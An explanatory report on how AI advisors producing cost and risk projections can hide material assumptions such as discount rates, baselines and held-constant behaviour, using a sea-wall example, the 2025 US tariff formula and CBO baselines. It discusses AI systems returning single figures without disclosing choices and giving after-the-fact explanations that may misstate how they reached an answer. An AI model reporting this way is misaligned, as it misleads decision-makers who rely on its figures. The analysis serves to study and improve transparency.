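# Hidden assumptions in quantitative projections by AI advisors

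## How an AI system produces a projection

An AI advisor is an AI system that people ask for analysis or numbers to inform a decision. Most are built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Ministries, central banks and companies ask these systems what a policy will cost, how large a risk is or what a benefit is worth, and often get one figure with a few paragraphs of explanation.

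That figure is usually a projection, which states what a quantity would be if certain conditions held. A forecast states what the quantity will be. "If rainfall keeps to the pattern of the last thirty years, the reservoir will be empty by 2041" is a projection. A wet decade would refute it only if the first clause were removed, making it a forecast. Readers can easily mistake a projection for a forecast when its conditions are left out.

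The baseline is what would happen without the policy or event, and the analyst measures the effect against it. A parameter is a number the analyst sets before running a calculation, such as the yearly rise in sea level. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down future costs and benefits to today's value. Each of these can be an assumption, which is something a projection takes as given without deriving it from the data at hand.

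### One request and the choices inside it

Suppose a ministry asks an AI advisor whether to build a sea wall. The wall costs $1 billion now and prevents a $5 billion loss in 50 years. The baseline is the same coast with no wall. To compare money now with money in 50 years, the analyst uses the present-value formula:

PV = D/(1+r)^t

Here D is the future loss avoided, r the discount rate and t the number of years. Discounting is compound interest in reverse. A dollar invested today at rate r grows to (1+r)^t dollars after t years, so a dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1+r)^t today.

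At a discount rate of 2%, the divisor is 1.02^50, or about 2.69, and the benefit is worth $1.86 billion today, which is more than the wall costs. At 4%, the divisor is about 7.11 and the benefit is worth $0.70 billion, which is less than the wall costs. The break-even rate is roughly 3.3%. Economists defend rates above and below that, partly on ethical grounds, and the ministry did not mention a rate.

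It left other things open too. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Version of the request | Benefit today at 2% | Benefit today at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion loss, as asked | $1.86 billion | $0.70 billion |
| The flood does $8 billion of damage | $2.97 billion | $1.13 billion |
| Property behind the wall grows in value by 1.5% a year | $3.91 billion | $1.48 billion |
| Only half of the loss counts | $0.93 billion | $0.35 billion |

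In the third row, $5 billion is the damage the flood would do today, and fifty years of growth raise it to $10.5 billion. In the last row, the ministry counts only residents' losses, and half the damage falls on others, such as the foreign owners of a port. The wall is worth its cost at either discount rate if the loss is larger or the town grows, but at neither rate if half the losses are left out. The request also treats the flood as certain, gives no upkeep costs, and does not specify whether the $5 billion is in today's prices, in which case the discount rate should exclude inflation.

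A human analyst would probably ring the ministry about some of the missing values, but an AI advisor may return an answer without asking. The source of those values, and whether anyone can find them afterwards, depends on how the system produced its number. It can state one from what it learned in training, write and run its own analysis code, or run a model that other people built.

### Stating a number from training

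*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a short guide for policymakers, describes how a language model generates an answer. The model splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick involves chance, the same request can produce different answers. The probabilities come from the training text, so the model is more likely to produce wording that is common there.

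In the sea wall example, a reply such as "at a standard rate of 4% the wall is not worthwhile" may contain 4% because sentences of that kind are a likely continuation of the prompt. Nobody picked the rate for this coast. Many current systems generate intermediate reasoning before they answer and may do the division correctly there, but the 4% still has the same origin. If the reply is only "no", the system may never have used a discount rate.

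Choices enter a projection through the building of the system and through the prompt, the text of the request. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), an econometric framework for researchers who use these tools, notes that builders make some of the design choices, often without the researcher seeing them.

Research on forecasting shows most clearly how much a projection can depend on the prompt. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) had language models imitate the panel of economists whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys each quarter. The prompt contained a forecaster's biography, current economic data and the panel's past median forecasts. For economic growth and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in 63–81% of the surveys. Removing the biographies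 raised the average error for real GDP growth by 4–15%, removing current data raised it by 8–37%, and removing the past median forecasts raised it by 53–757%. A large part of the accuracy therefore came from the information in the prompt, and the ministry in the example supplied only two amounts and a date.

The wording of a prompt matters as well as its content. *Prompting for Policy* (2025), which compares language-model forecasts for the euro area with those of the European Central Bank's expert survey, starts from the observation that output is highly sensitive to a prompt's content and even its formatting. Ludwig and colleagues found something similar in data analysis, rather than projection. They used language models to label texts in finance and political economy, then ran regressions on the labels. Switching the model or rephrasing the prompt changed the estimates in size, in statistical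 significance and sometimes in sign.

A projection produced this way leaves only the prompt, the reply and, with some systems, the intermediate reasoning as a record. A reviewer can ask the question again to see whether the answer changes, but there may be no calculation to rerun.

### Writing and running code

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files and write and run programs. To evaluate the sea wall, an agent might download tide records, fit a curve to past extreme sea levels, match the flood zone to a property register and compute a present value. Each step involves an analytic choice, which is a choice between defensible options. The agent must choose which gauge to use and how many years of tide records, whether to value a house at its market price or the cost of rebuilding it, and what discount rate to apply, which it sets in one line of a script.

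Even a simple lookup involves such choices. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues), a March 2026 overview from the Bank for International Settlements, describes chains of agents that the Bank of Thailand and the European Central Bank have built to fetch statistics. In the paper's sample workflow, a user asks for last year's inflation rate in Germany and Thailand. The chain first rewrites "last year" as 2024, then splits the question by country, and a further agent writes the database request. Rewriting the date is sensible, but it is still an interpretation, and "inflation rate" leaves open which price index to use. A ministry's question about "the loss" from a flood is much more ambiguous.

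The record can be much better here than for a number from training. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, searches for good energy system designs. A launch script simulates the default design as experiment 1. The agent then runs experiments 2 to 51, each time editing a configuration file, running a simulator and using the results so far to choose the next change. Small programs that run before and after every command enforce the rules independently of the language model and save each configuration. The task is design rather than projection, and the simulator already existed, but the same kind of log for a projection would let a reviewer open any run and see what the agent had set.

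With a saved script, the ministry's economist can replace 4% with 2% and get the new answer in seconds. But the script doesn't list the other choices the agent could have made. An economist who sees that the agent used thirty years of tide records has to try sixty to find out what result that would have given. And the person who decides about the wall normally receives a memo without the script.

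### Operating an existing model

Many ministries already own flood models, tax models or models of the whole economy, and an AI advisor can run one of these. In that case, the people who built the model wrote its equations, and the advisor turns a request in words into the inputs the model requires.

In the most limited version, the language model only drafts inputs for a simulation. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) describes a simulation of how households take up solar panels. The language model drafts conservative, balanced and optimistic settings for how strongly households respond to factors such as payback time and grants, and it helps specify scenarios for loan rates and electricity prices. People review these drafts, reject or revise the implausible ones, and lock the rest before the simulation starts, and the language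 model plays no part in the run.

In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) applied their system to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, using 16 existing models of oil, gas, shipping, water, fertiliser and the wider economy across five scenarios. For each scenario, the language model writes a story of how the crisis unfolds, extracts numbers from it (such as how long the disruption lasts and how much production stops), converts them into each model's inputs, runs the models in order and writes up the results. Analysts must approve the stories, then the extracted numbers, then the write-up. Most of the 16 models ran as simplified formulas calibrated to published studies, so Golden and colleagues call their figures projections rather than forecasts.

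Each reported number also has a chain of provenance, which links it back through the model's output and input to the extracted parameter and the story it came from. Two episodes show why this is useful. Under the mildest scenario, one model returned a fall in world GDP of 15.7%, far out of line with everything else. The system flagged the figure but kept it. A rerun that an analyst had approved gave 0.157%, exactly a hundredth of the first figure, as a mix-up between percentages and fractions would produce. In another scenario, four models all showed an oil-price rise of 58.3% because the system had passed one model's price on to the others, so the matching figures were not evidence of strong agreement.

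The weak point is the step where the system turns a story into numbers. Golden and colleagues forbid the language model to originate any quantity, a rule that seems to hold for the reported results but is looser for inputs. In the scenario where Gulf infrastructure collapses, no water model ran, so the system fell back on the size of water shock that the language model had extracted from its own story. The team acknowledges that this kind of extraction could be systematically biased and that it has not measured the bias. In the sea wall case, the corresponding step converts "a $5 billion loss in 50 years" into settings for a flood model, and a reviewer should check that step first.

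Choices can enter even earlier, when someone decides what the model will cover. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) goes through the stages of building a simulation and suggests using a language model to frame the question, describe the simulated people and propose rules for their behaviour. It advises modellers to treat the output as provisional. If an advisor helped to set a flood model's boundary at the district line, losses outside the district would be excluded before anyone entered a parameter.

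### Who uses AI for this work

Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policy. Producing a projection is mainly interpretation. Most documented use of language models in government is in the other three functions.

According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 member countries use AI of any kind to support policymaking. Governments most often use generative AI, the kind that produces text, to help officials with drafting, search and similar tasks (56% of countries). They also use it to produce summaries and reports that inform decisions (42%) and to help with policy documents (36%). Germany and the United States did not take part. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so use is probably higher now.

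Finance ministries use AI to make projections, though this is often machine learning, an older form of AI that uses statistical methods to find patterns in data. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) describes an Australian model that simulates the lifetime finances of people on veterans' benefits and informs policy costings. The paper reports that nobody can fully understand the assumptions of the most accurate forecasting models, and that governments therefore focus on using AI to improve human modelling rather than replace it.

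Central banks may be less advanced in using AI for forecasting than they first appear. In the SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a survey of 19 Asia-Pacific institutions, 95% named economic analysis and forecasting as an application. But the survey included pilot projects and defined AI broadly enough to cover decision trees, and only 11 of the 19 reported use in macroeconomic research and modelling departments. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bank of Canada's research as mostly machine learning and text analysis so far. It considers running multiple model simulations well suited to automation, but insists that a central bank must be able to trace how a result came about. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports a survey in which over 60% of central bank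 respondents said that AI did not yet support their core operations.

For officials who use language models, Fourie and colleagues propose five principles, whose initials spell CRAFT. Control means that people decide what the language model is for, stay able to do the work without it, and choose the model, data and infrastructure instead of accepting a provider's defaults. Rigour means treating output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and tested it with human expertise. Accountability requires a named person who answers for each decision. Fairness requires officials to look for groups and perspectives that the training data under-represent, and to include them using other sources. Transparency means disclosing where and how they used the language model, giving more detail as its role moves from wording to substance.

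A present value for a sea wall is plainly a matter of substance. Yet a ministry could meet the letter of the transparency principle by writing that a language model helped to estimate the benefit, without telling readers that the discount rate was 4%. Rigour helps with part of the problem, because checking against sources will catch a misquoted tide record. But the ministry cannot choose between two defensible discount rates by checking sources alone.

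## When an assumption is hidden and when it matters

If the ministry reads only that the wall "is not worthwhile", it cannot object to the 4% discount rate behind that verdict, because it does not know that the advisor used one. To state exactly what is missing, write the projection as a function:

y = f(q, a)

Here q is the question, a is the list of assumptions, f is whatever turns them into a result (a formula, a script, a model of the economy) and y is the number. An assumption is hidden if the intended reader cannot find it in the delivered work. An assumption is material if replacing it with another defensible one, and keeping the rest fixed, changes the decision.

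The ministry builds the wall if y is above $1 billion. It would build at a discount rate of 2% and refuse at 4%, and economists defend both rates, so the choice of rate is material. Whether the rate is material depends on the decision as much as on the rate itself. If the wall cost $100 million, it would be worth building at any rate up to about 8%, and an advisor that left out the rate would have hidden an assumption that didn't affect the decision.

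*HiddenLens* (2026), which presents a system for finding gaps in software requirements, gives a related definition, in which information is hidden if a programmer needs it to implement a requirement correctly but the requirement omits it. It treats ambiguous wording, which has several conflicting readings, and vague wording as separate faults. A question to an AI advisor can have all three faults, but an advisor that returns a single number turns them all into hidden assumptions. For example, if "the loss" could mean market value or rebuilding cost and the advisor uses market value without saying so, the ambiguity in the question becomes a hidden assumption in the answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), on how language models handle ambiguous questions, makes the same point about a single best guess.

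The closest parallel to materiality is in accounting. IFRS Practice Statement 2, guidance from the International Accounting Standards Board, treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could plausibly influence the investors and lenders who rely on a company's accounts. In one of its examples, a company writes down the value of a coal-fired power station. No rule requires the company to publish the assumptions behind the new value, but it discloses how likely it thought new carbon regulation was because this could affect investors' decisions. The accounting test is looser than the one used here, since information need only influence a decision, not reverse it.

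The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted in a Cato Institute article, calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change a model's conclusion. For example, a minimum wage reduces employment if employers take wages as given, but may increase it if they can influence wages. Rodrik's test suits this question because one description of employers is closer to the truth. It helps little with a discount rate chosen on ethical grounds, because neither 2% nor 4% is more realistic. The word "defensible" applies to both kinds of assumption.

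### Errors, invented facts, bias and uncertainty ranges

An error, such as the mistaken 15.7% fall in world GDP from the Strait of Hormuz analysis, has a correct replacement, so nobody would defend it as one option among several. An invented fact, such as a tide gauge that does not exist, is also wrong, and a reader can catch it by checking the source.

Checking sources does not catch a hidden assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, systems that search for documents and write long reports from them. They removed details such as the period or the population from complete research questions, then scored the agents' answers against the original questions. Scores fell for a large proportion of questions even when only one detail was missing. But in the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents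 that supported the claims did not change significantly, even though the agents were answering somewhat different questions.

Political bias is one possible cause of a hidden assumption. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005), written for the Dutch environmental assessment agency, identifies three others that can influence an analyst's choices: the analyst's discipline, a preference for a certain approach, and a shortage of time. An engineer who values houses at rebuilding cost out of professional habit may have no political motive. Conversely, an advisor can have a strong political slant without hiding it, if it states the assumptions that reflect the slant.

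Hidden assumptions are harder to spot behind an uncertainty range, because the range looks like a disclosure. Borgonovo (2022), in *Mind the Assumptions*, works through a 1913 formula for how much stock to order. With single values for monthly demand, set-up cost and unit price, the formula gives 224.5 units. With a range for each, it gives about 100 to 400 units. But the analyst chose those input ranges and treated every value inside them as equally likely. The formula also assumes steady demand, so the output range doesn't account for demand that comes in bursts, however wide it is.

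Published ranges have the same problem. The OECD's PISA tests compare the skills of 15-year-olds across countries. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) point out that the organisers report only the standard error of each country's score. That leaves out the effect of excluding some pupils, who in past rounds made up more than 5% of potential participants in some countries. A Dutch projection of deaths and hospital admissions from ozone treated the relative risk as the only source of uncertainty in the step from concentration to health effect. Experts convened by Kloprogge and colleagues listed that assumption among the calculation's weak links.

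### Facts and values, numbers and structure

The $5 billion loss is a factual assumption that better surveys could improve. Whether to count the losses of a port's foreign owners is a value assumption, which no survey can settle. The discount rate involves both, since people who agree about future growth may still disagree about how much weight future people deserve. The type of assumption affects who should choose its replacement. An engineer can correct the loss estimate, but the ministry should decide whose losses count.

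Some assumptions are numbers, such as the discount rate, which anyone with the script can change. Others are structural, meaning that they concern the form of f. The sea wall request describes one flood, in year 50. Suppose instead that a $5 billion flood has a 2% chance of happening in each of the next 50 years and that the town rebuilds each time. The expected losses still add up to $5 billion before discounting, but many of them come much earlier. The wall's benefit rises from $1.86 billion to $3.14 billion at a 2% discount rate, and from $0.70 billion to $2.15 billion at 4%. The ministry should now build at either rate, whereas before the decision depended on the rate. Changing only the numbers in the original formula would never reveal this. In a larger model, replacing one assumption can mean building a new model, as Kloprogge and colleagues observe.

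Knowing why an assumption was made also helps. *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005) notes that economists often adopt unrealistic assumptions because they take an effect to be negligible, or because they could not solve the problem otherwise. *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks, 2006) therefore separates the assumption that a factor is absent from the assumption that explains why it was left out. If an advisor assumed a single flood because "the timing makes little difference", the ministry could test that claim and find it false. An advisor that assumed a single flood to keep the formula short would have made no claim about how much the assumption matters.

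### Hard cases

Whether a discount rate in an appendix is hidden depends on what one may expect of the reader. Under the accounting guidance, a company may expect readers to have a reasonable knowledge of business and to read diligently. By that standard, a rate in a short appendix under a clear heading is not hidden, even if the minister never reads it. The same rate on line 140 of a 200-line log probably is, because under IFRS guidance companies should also avoid obscuring material information with too much immaterial detail. Even a complete list of assumptions is not enough if readers can't tell which ones are critical. Rodrik holds that economic models are transparent about their critical assumptions, but Mäki (2018), in *Rights and wrongs of economic modelling*, replies that somebody has to point them out in a commentary written for a particular purpose and audience. Nor is it enough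 for the rate to appear in a treasury manual or the AI provider's documentation, since a company must put material information in its accounts even if it has already published it elsewhere.

Another hard case is a default that came from training text and that nobody chose. The definition counts it as hidden even though no one hid it, because a reader who cannot find the 4% is no better off if a language model produced it as a likely phrase than if an economist concealed it. Human analysts also make assumptions without choosing them. Kloprogge and colleagues describe a choice as a sequence that begins with noticing that there is something to choose, and an analyst who makes an implicit assumption skips that step. An explicit assumption often brings implicit ones with it. For example, an analyst who decides to use thirty years of tide records has also assumed, perhaps without noticing, that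 those years resemble the next fifty.

Wen and colleagues found signs of something similar in their research agents. When they removed limits on a question's scope, more of the words in the agents' searches could not be traced to the question, earlier searches or the documents found. They suggest that the agents filled the gap with what they had learned in training. This evidence is indirect, because failing to trace a word to those sources doesn't prove that it came from training.

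Some premises come from the user, such as the $5 billion that the ministry supplied. That figure is hardly hidden from the official who typed it. But if the official forwards the advisor's memo to parliament without the prompt, and the memo gives only the result, the premise is hidden from the new readers. Whether the figure counts as part of q or a makes no difference, because the projection assumes it either way. An advisor can avoid the problem by repeating the user's premises in its answer.

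An assumption that every expert shares may be hidden from a minister and still not be material, if no defensible alternative exists. But expert agreement doesn't establish that there is no such alternative. Kloprogge and colleagues score agreement among peers separately from agreement among stakeholders, the people with an interest in the outcome. All coastal engineers might value a fishing harbour by its market price, while the people who live there would not. What counts as defensible also changes over time. The ozone projection assumed that today's worst-case weather would also be the worst case in the future. An analyst might once have passed over that assumption as routine, but it was one of the projection's weak links.

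The last case is the hardest to fit to the definition. If a language model replied "no" without ever using a discount rate, the process that produced the answer contains no discount rate to call an assumption. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) suggest a way round this. They believe that virtually all economic analysis rests on models, even where readers have to infer the model from the context, and that criticism often starts by making the model explicit. For the sea wall, "no" is correct only if the discount rate is above 3.27%, the loss is smaller than $5 billion, or something else in the calculation differs. If the ministry accepts the answer, it has to accept at least one of these. Such an implied assumption would justify the answer, but it is not evidence of how the system arrived at it, and an explanation that presented it as the system's reasoning might be false.

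### The endless list

Nobody could list all the assumptions behind the sea wall projection. They include that the currency survives, that the town does not move inland, and that no enemy blows up the wall. If disclosure means listing them all, it is impossible, and an advisor can hardly be blamed for not doing it.

Philosophers know the problem from *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clauses. *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (Strevens 2012) gives the example of a government that prints money to pay its debts, which usually raises inflation but may not if people hoard the notes in mattresses. Some philosophers think a full list of such exceptions would be infinitely long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) uses the example "Birds can fly". No finite list of exceptions would cover every bird that cannot fly. According to the entry, such a statement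 tends to be false if it has a finite list of conditions, but risks being true of anything if it has the clause "if nothing interferes".

"The benefit is $1.86 billion, all else being equal" has the second fault. No future event could refute it, and the ministry learns little from it. Strevens defends such clauses in science, arguing that they refer to the conditions under which a particular causal mechanism operates unimpeded, even when the scientists using the clauses can't list those conditions. The statement may therefore have some content, but this doesn't help the ministry because, as Strevens accepts, people who use such a statement can't always recognise when its conditions hold. A general disclaimer at the foot of a memo therefore doesn't reveal any particular assumption.

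In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, Kowalenko proposes replacing the ceteris paribus clause with conditions taken from the regression model that researchers used to interpret their data, and illustrates this with three studies in human biology. The list of conditions is finite because a regression has a limited number of variables. An advisor that ran code could similarly list the settings in its script. But such a list contains only what is in the model, so it would omit the port if the advisor never considered it.

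A better answer to the objection is that a reader needs only the material assumptions, those whose replacement would change the decision at hand. Archimedes' model of the lever leaves out colour and brand, which, as Borgonovo remarks, matter for selling an airport trolley but not for its physics. In practice the list can be short. Kloprogge and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind a projection of the growing season and 24 behind the ozone projection, and their experts cut these to seven and four key assumptions respectively.

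But nobody can judge whether an assumption is material until someone notices it, and asking the people who built the model may not be enough. Lo Piano and colleagues quote the philosopher Elijah Millgram's observation that modellers usually cannot remember many of their own assumptions unless they redo the work.

### Assumptions that matter only together

Even when the list of assumptions is complete, checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose the ministry's rules allow discount rates from 2% to 3%, and its engineers could defend any loss estimate between $3 billion and $5 billion. The advisor uses 2% and $5 billion.

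| Discount rate | Benefit if the loss is $5 billion | Benefit if the loss is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.86 billion | $1.11 billion |
| 3% | $1.14 billion | $0.68 billion |

Raising the rate to 3% alone leaves a benefit of $1.14 billion, and cutting the loss to $3 billion alone leaves $1.11 billion. Both are more than the wall costs, so neither assumption is material by the definition above. An advisor that disclosed only material assumptions could therefore leave out both. But with both changes the benefit is $0.68 billion, which is less than the wall costs, and the ministry should not build.

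The main reason is the threshold. Each change alone removes about 40% of the benefit, and the wall stops being worthwhile once 46% has gone. The two changes also interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but here the interaction leaves more of the benefit intact. The separate reductions of $0.72 billion and $0.74 billion would leave only $0.40 billion if they added up, but more remains because the higher rate applies to a smaller loss. In other models, interactions can make a joint change worse than the separate tests suggest.

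According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about one factor's effect with the others held constant is true at every level of those others only if the causes do not interact, and in moderately complex systems they usually interact. Modellers still often test one factor at a time. Lo Piano and colleagues report that the vast majority of sensitivity analyses in economic evaluations of nutrition and public health do this, although the models are probably not additive.

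The definition therefore has to cover groups. A set of assumptions is material if replacing all of them together, each with a defensible alternative, changes the decision. The accounting guidance similarly requires a company to consider whether items that are immaterial alone would influence readers in combination. This rule is hard to apply because the 23 assumptions behind the growing-season projection form 253 pairs and, with only two options per assumption, more than eight million combinations. Seven key assumptions give 128 combinations, but experts who rank assumptions one by one may already have discarded one that matters in combination with another.

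With only a few assumptions, an advisor can report where the decision changes. The break-even discount rate is the r at which the benefit equals the cost:

r = (D/C)^(1/t) − 1

C is the cost of the wall. The break-even rate is 5^(1/50) − 1, or 3.27%, for a $5 billion loss and 2.22% for a $3 billion loss. A ministry that has both figures can see that a 3% rate is acceptable with the larger loss but not with the smaller one. It still would not see that the calculation treats the flood as certain, because the formula has no term for the chance of a flood. At a 2% rate and a $5 billion loss, the expected benefit falls below the cost if that chance is less than about 54%.

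## What a projection holds constant

The sea wall calculation leaves out both the chance of a flood and what people would do with or without the wall. In its baseline, nobody on the coast acts for fifty years. If residents without a wall would raise their houses, cutting the loss from $5 billion to $3 billion, the wall would save only $3 billion, and its benefit at a 2% discount rate would fall from $1.86 billion to $1.11 billion.

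The calculation also assumes that people's behaviour won't change after the ministry builds the wall. Suppose the flood has a 10% chance of overtopping the wall, so that the wall saves $4.5 billion on average. At a 3% discount rate, that saving is worth $1.03 billion today, just above the cost. But a wall encourages people to build behind it. If they double the property at risk, a flood that overtops the wall does $10 billion of damage, the average saving falls to $4 billion, and its value today falls to $0.91 billion. On these figures the ministry should not build the wall, unless it also counts what the new owners gain from living there.

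Analysts usually hold the structure of the system constant too, for example when they assume that tides over the next fifty years will resemble past records. In practice, "all else being equal" stands for a set of things held constant. Holding something constant does little harm unless the policy itself would change it.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind in 1976, about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique* sets out the ingredients of such a model, which one can write as:

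y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences such as policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of fixed parameters, for example how much of an extra dollar people spend. Economists estimate θ from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they change x, keep F and θ the same, and calculate y.

Lucas objected to holding F and θ constant. Both summarise how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the decisions and the parameters. The old θ therefore describes the economy under the old policy. As the economist Herschel Grossman put it more exactly, if people take account of the process that actually generates what they form expectations about, the parameters of that process enter their decision rules.

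In an invented example, inflation has averaged 2% for years, and past data fit the line "inflation = 7 − unemployment", both in per cent. A government that trusts the line aims for 4% inflation and expects unemployment to fall from 5% to 3%. But suppose the true relation is "inflation = expected inflation + 5 − unemployment". The 7 was constant only because everyone expected 2% inflation. After a short interval, people expect 4%, the line becomes "inflation = 9 − unemployment", and unemployment is back at 5% with inflation still at 4%. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on an economics blog, traces Lucas's motivation to an earlier argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, and notes that Lucas acknowledged the main point was not entirely original.

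Lucas's followers tried to avoid the problem by building models on "deep" parameters, such as tastes and technology, which a policy should not affect. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) objects that these models are open to the critique too, because they assume, among other things, that people correctly anticipate future prices. That seems a strong assumption for the first years of a policy that has never been tried.

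Other economists accept Lucas's logic and still use estimated equations. Their best defence is that Lucas showed θ can move when policy changes, but not how far, and it may hardly move when the change is small and of a familiar kind. Grossman's work points to a further complication, which is that policymakers also respond to the economy. An analyst who treats policy as set freely from outside leaves out the government's responses while allowing for everyone else's.

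The critique applies both to an AI advisor that fits a curve to past data and to one that repeats an estimate from its training text. In both cases, someone has to ask whether the new policy resembles those in effect when the data were generated.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

The tariffs that the United States announced on 2 April 2025 did not resemble recent policy. They covered practically every country, at rates from 10% to 50%, and President Trump presented them as half of what each country charged American goods. That evening, as Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) recounts, the journalist James Surowiecki worked out that the supposed foreign rate was simply the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from it. The administration then published a formula with more terms. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a note from the Office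 of the US Trade Representative, describes the result as the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance. With the elasticity written as a positive number, it is:

tariff = (m − x)/(ε × φ × m)

In the formula, m is US imports from the country and x is US exports to it. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and USTR set it at 4. The pass-through, φ, is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices, and USTR set it at 0.25. Roberts (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* that the two parameters cancel, because 4 times 0.25 is 1. The formula therefore reduces to Surowiecki's division.

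For Indonesia, the US deficit was $17.9 billion on imports of $28 billion. The formula gives a tariff of 64%, and the announced tariff was half of that, 32%. In the formula, a 64% tariff raises import prices by a quarter as much, 16%. With an elasticity of 4, imports fall by 64%, from $28 billion to $10.1 billion, which is what the United States sells to Indonesia.

Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the conservative American Enterprise Institute argued in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that the pass-through should be about 0.945. The formula requires the response of import prices, but USTR justified its 0.25 with evidence on retail prices. The study USTR cited, by Alberto Cavallo and co-authors, found that tariffs passed through almost fully to import prices. Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025) reported that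 Cavallo said it was unclear whether the administration had used the findings properly. Later evidence supports the higher value. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) put the pass-through of the 2025 tariffs at between 80% and 100%, with a main estimate of 90%.

USTR's note also mentions recent evidence for a long-run elasticity near 2, but USTR used higher estimates "to be conservative". The table applies both alternatives to Indonesia.

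| Elasticity | Pass-through | Tariff that balances trade | Half of it | Tariff after the 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 64% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 17% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 128% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 34% | 17% | 17% |

With Corinth and Veuger's value alone, Indonesia and most other countries in their list drop to the minimum rate, and Vietnam's rate falls from 46% to 12.2%. The corrected pass-through of 0.945 also shows a fault in the form of the equation. Indonesia's announced 32% rate would raise import prices by 30% and cut imports by 121%, which is impossible. The formula treats every response as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes.

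Even with the pass-through corrected, the formula still holds other reactions constant. USTR's note assumes that two of them, exchange-rate effects and "general equilibrium" effects (knock-on effects through the rest of the economy), are small enough to ignore. But most trade models predict that broad tariffs strengthen the dollar, which makes imports cheaper again and American exports more expensive. The formula also holds exports at $10.1 billion, so it assumes that Indonesia neither retaliates nor buys less because it earns less. It leaves out American buyers who switch to a third country, which would shrink one deficit and enlarge another. And it uses the same elasticity for every product and trading partner. LAist makes the point about elasticity with the examples of bananas, oil and computers, though it grants that the formula has some basic economic logic.

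Some of these fixed assumptions held up. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that most US exports faced no retaliatory tariffs, except in China. US tariffs changed more. The administration suspended the country-specific rates within days, and USTR lists many later orders and trade deals, including a 20 February 2026 order that ended certain tariff actions. As of December 2025, 57% of imports still entered duty-free.

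Chatbots may have had a part in this, but nobody has established that they did. Roberts relays a test by The Verge, a technology news site, in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of the formula when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. Some versions matched less closely, such as an answer from Claude, quoted in the Washington Examiner, that divides the deficit by total trade, which gives 47% for Indonesia. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports that Grok's answer included the caveat that the method assumes tariffs directly reduce imports, an assumption that USTR's note presents as fact. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*, the Commerce Secretary denied any use of AI. Even Ball's hostile commentary, *Were Trump’s idiotic tariffs really generated by AI?*, calls the resemblance "nowhere near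 proof". A formula this simple could easily occur to an official without help.

### One budget law, two baselines

For the US tax and spending law of July 2025, changing only the baseline turned an estimated cost into a saving. Much of the law made permanent tax cuts from 2017 that were due to expire after 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, normally has to assume that existing laws run as written. Under this current-law baseline, the tax cuts end, so extending them costs money. For the Senate's debate, the chairman of its budget committee adjusted the baseline to treat 26 of the 2017 provisions as already extended, so extending them added no cost under this current-policy baseline, as explained in CBO's estimate of the Senate bill (CBO, 2025).

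| Change in US deficits, 2025–2034 | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title of the Senate bill, June 2025 | nearly $3.5 trillion higher | $0.3 trillion lower |
| Whole law as enacted, July 2025 | $3.39 trillion higher | $0.37 trillion lower |

All four figures are CBO's. The first row comes from CBO's letter *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). In the second row, the increase comes from CBO's final estimate (2025) and the decrease from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). The gap of almost $3.8 trillion between the two columns is essentially the cost of the extensions.

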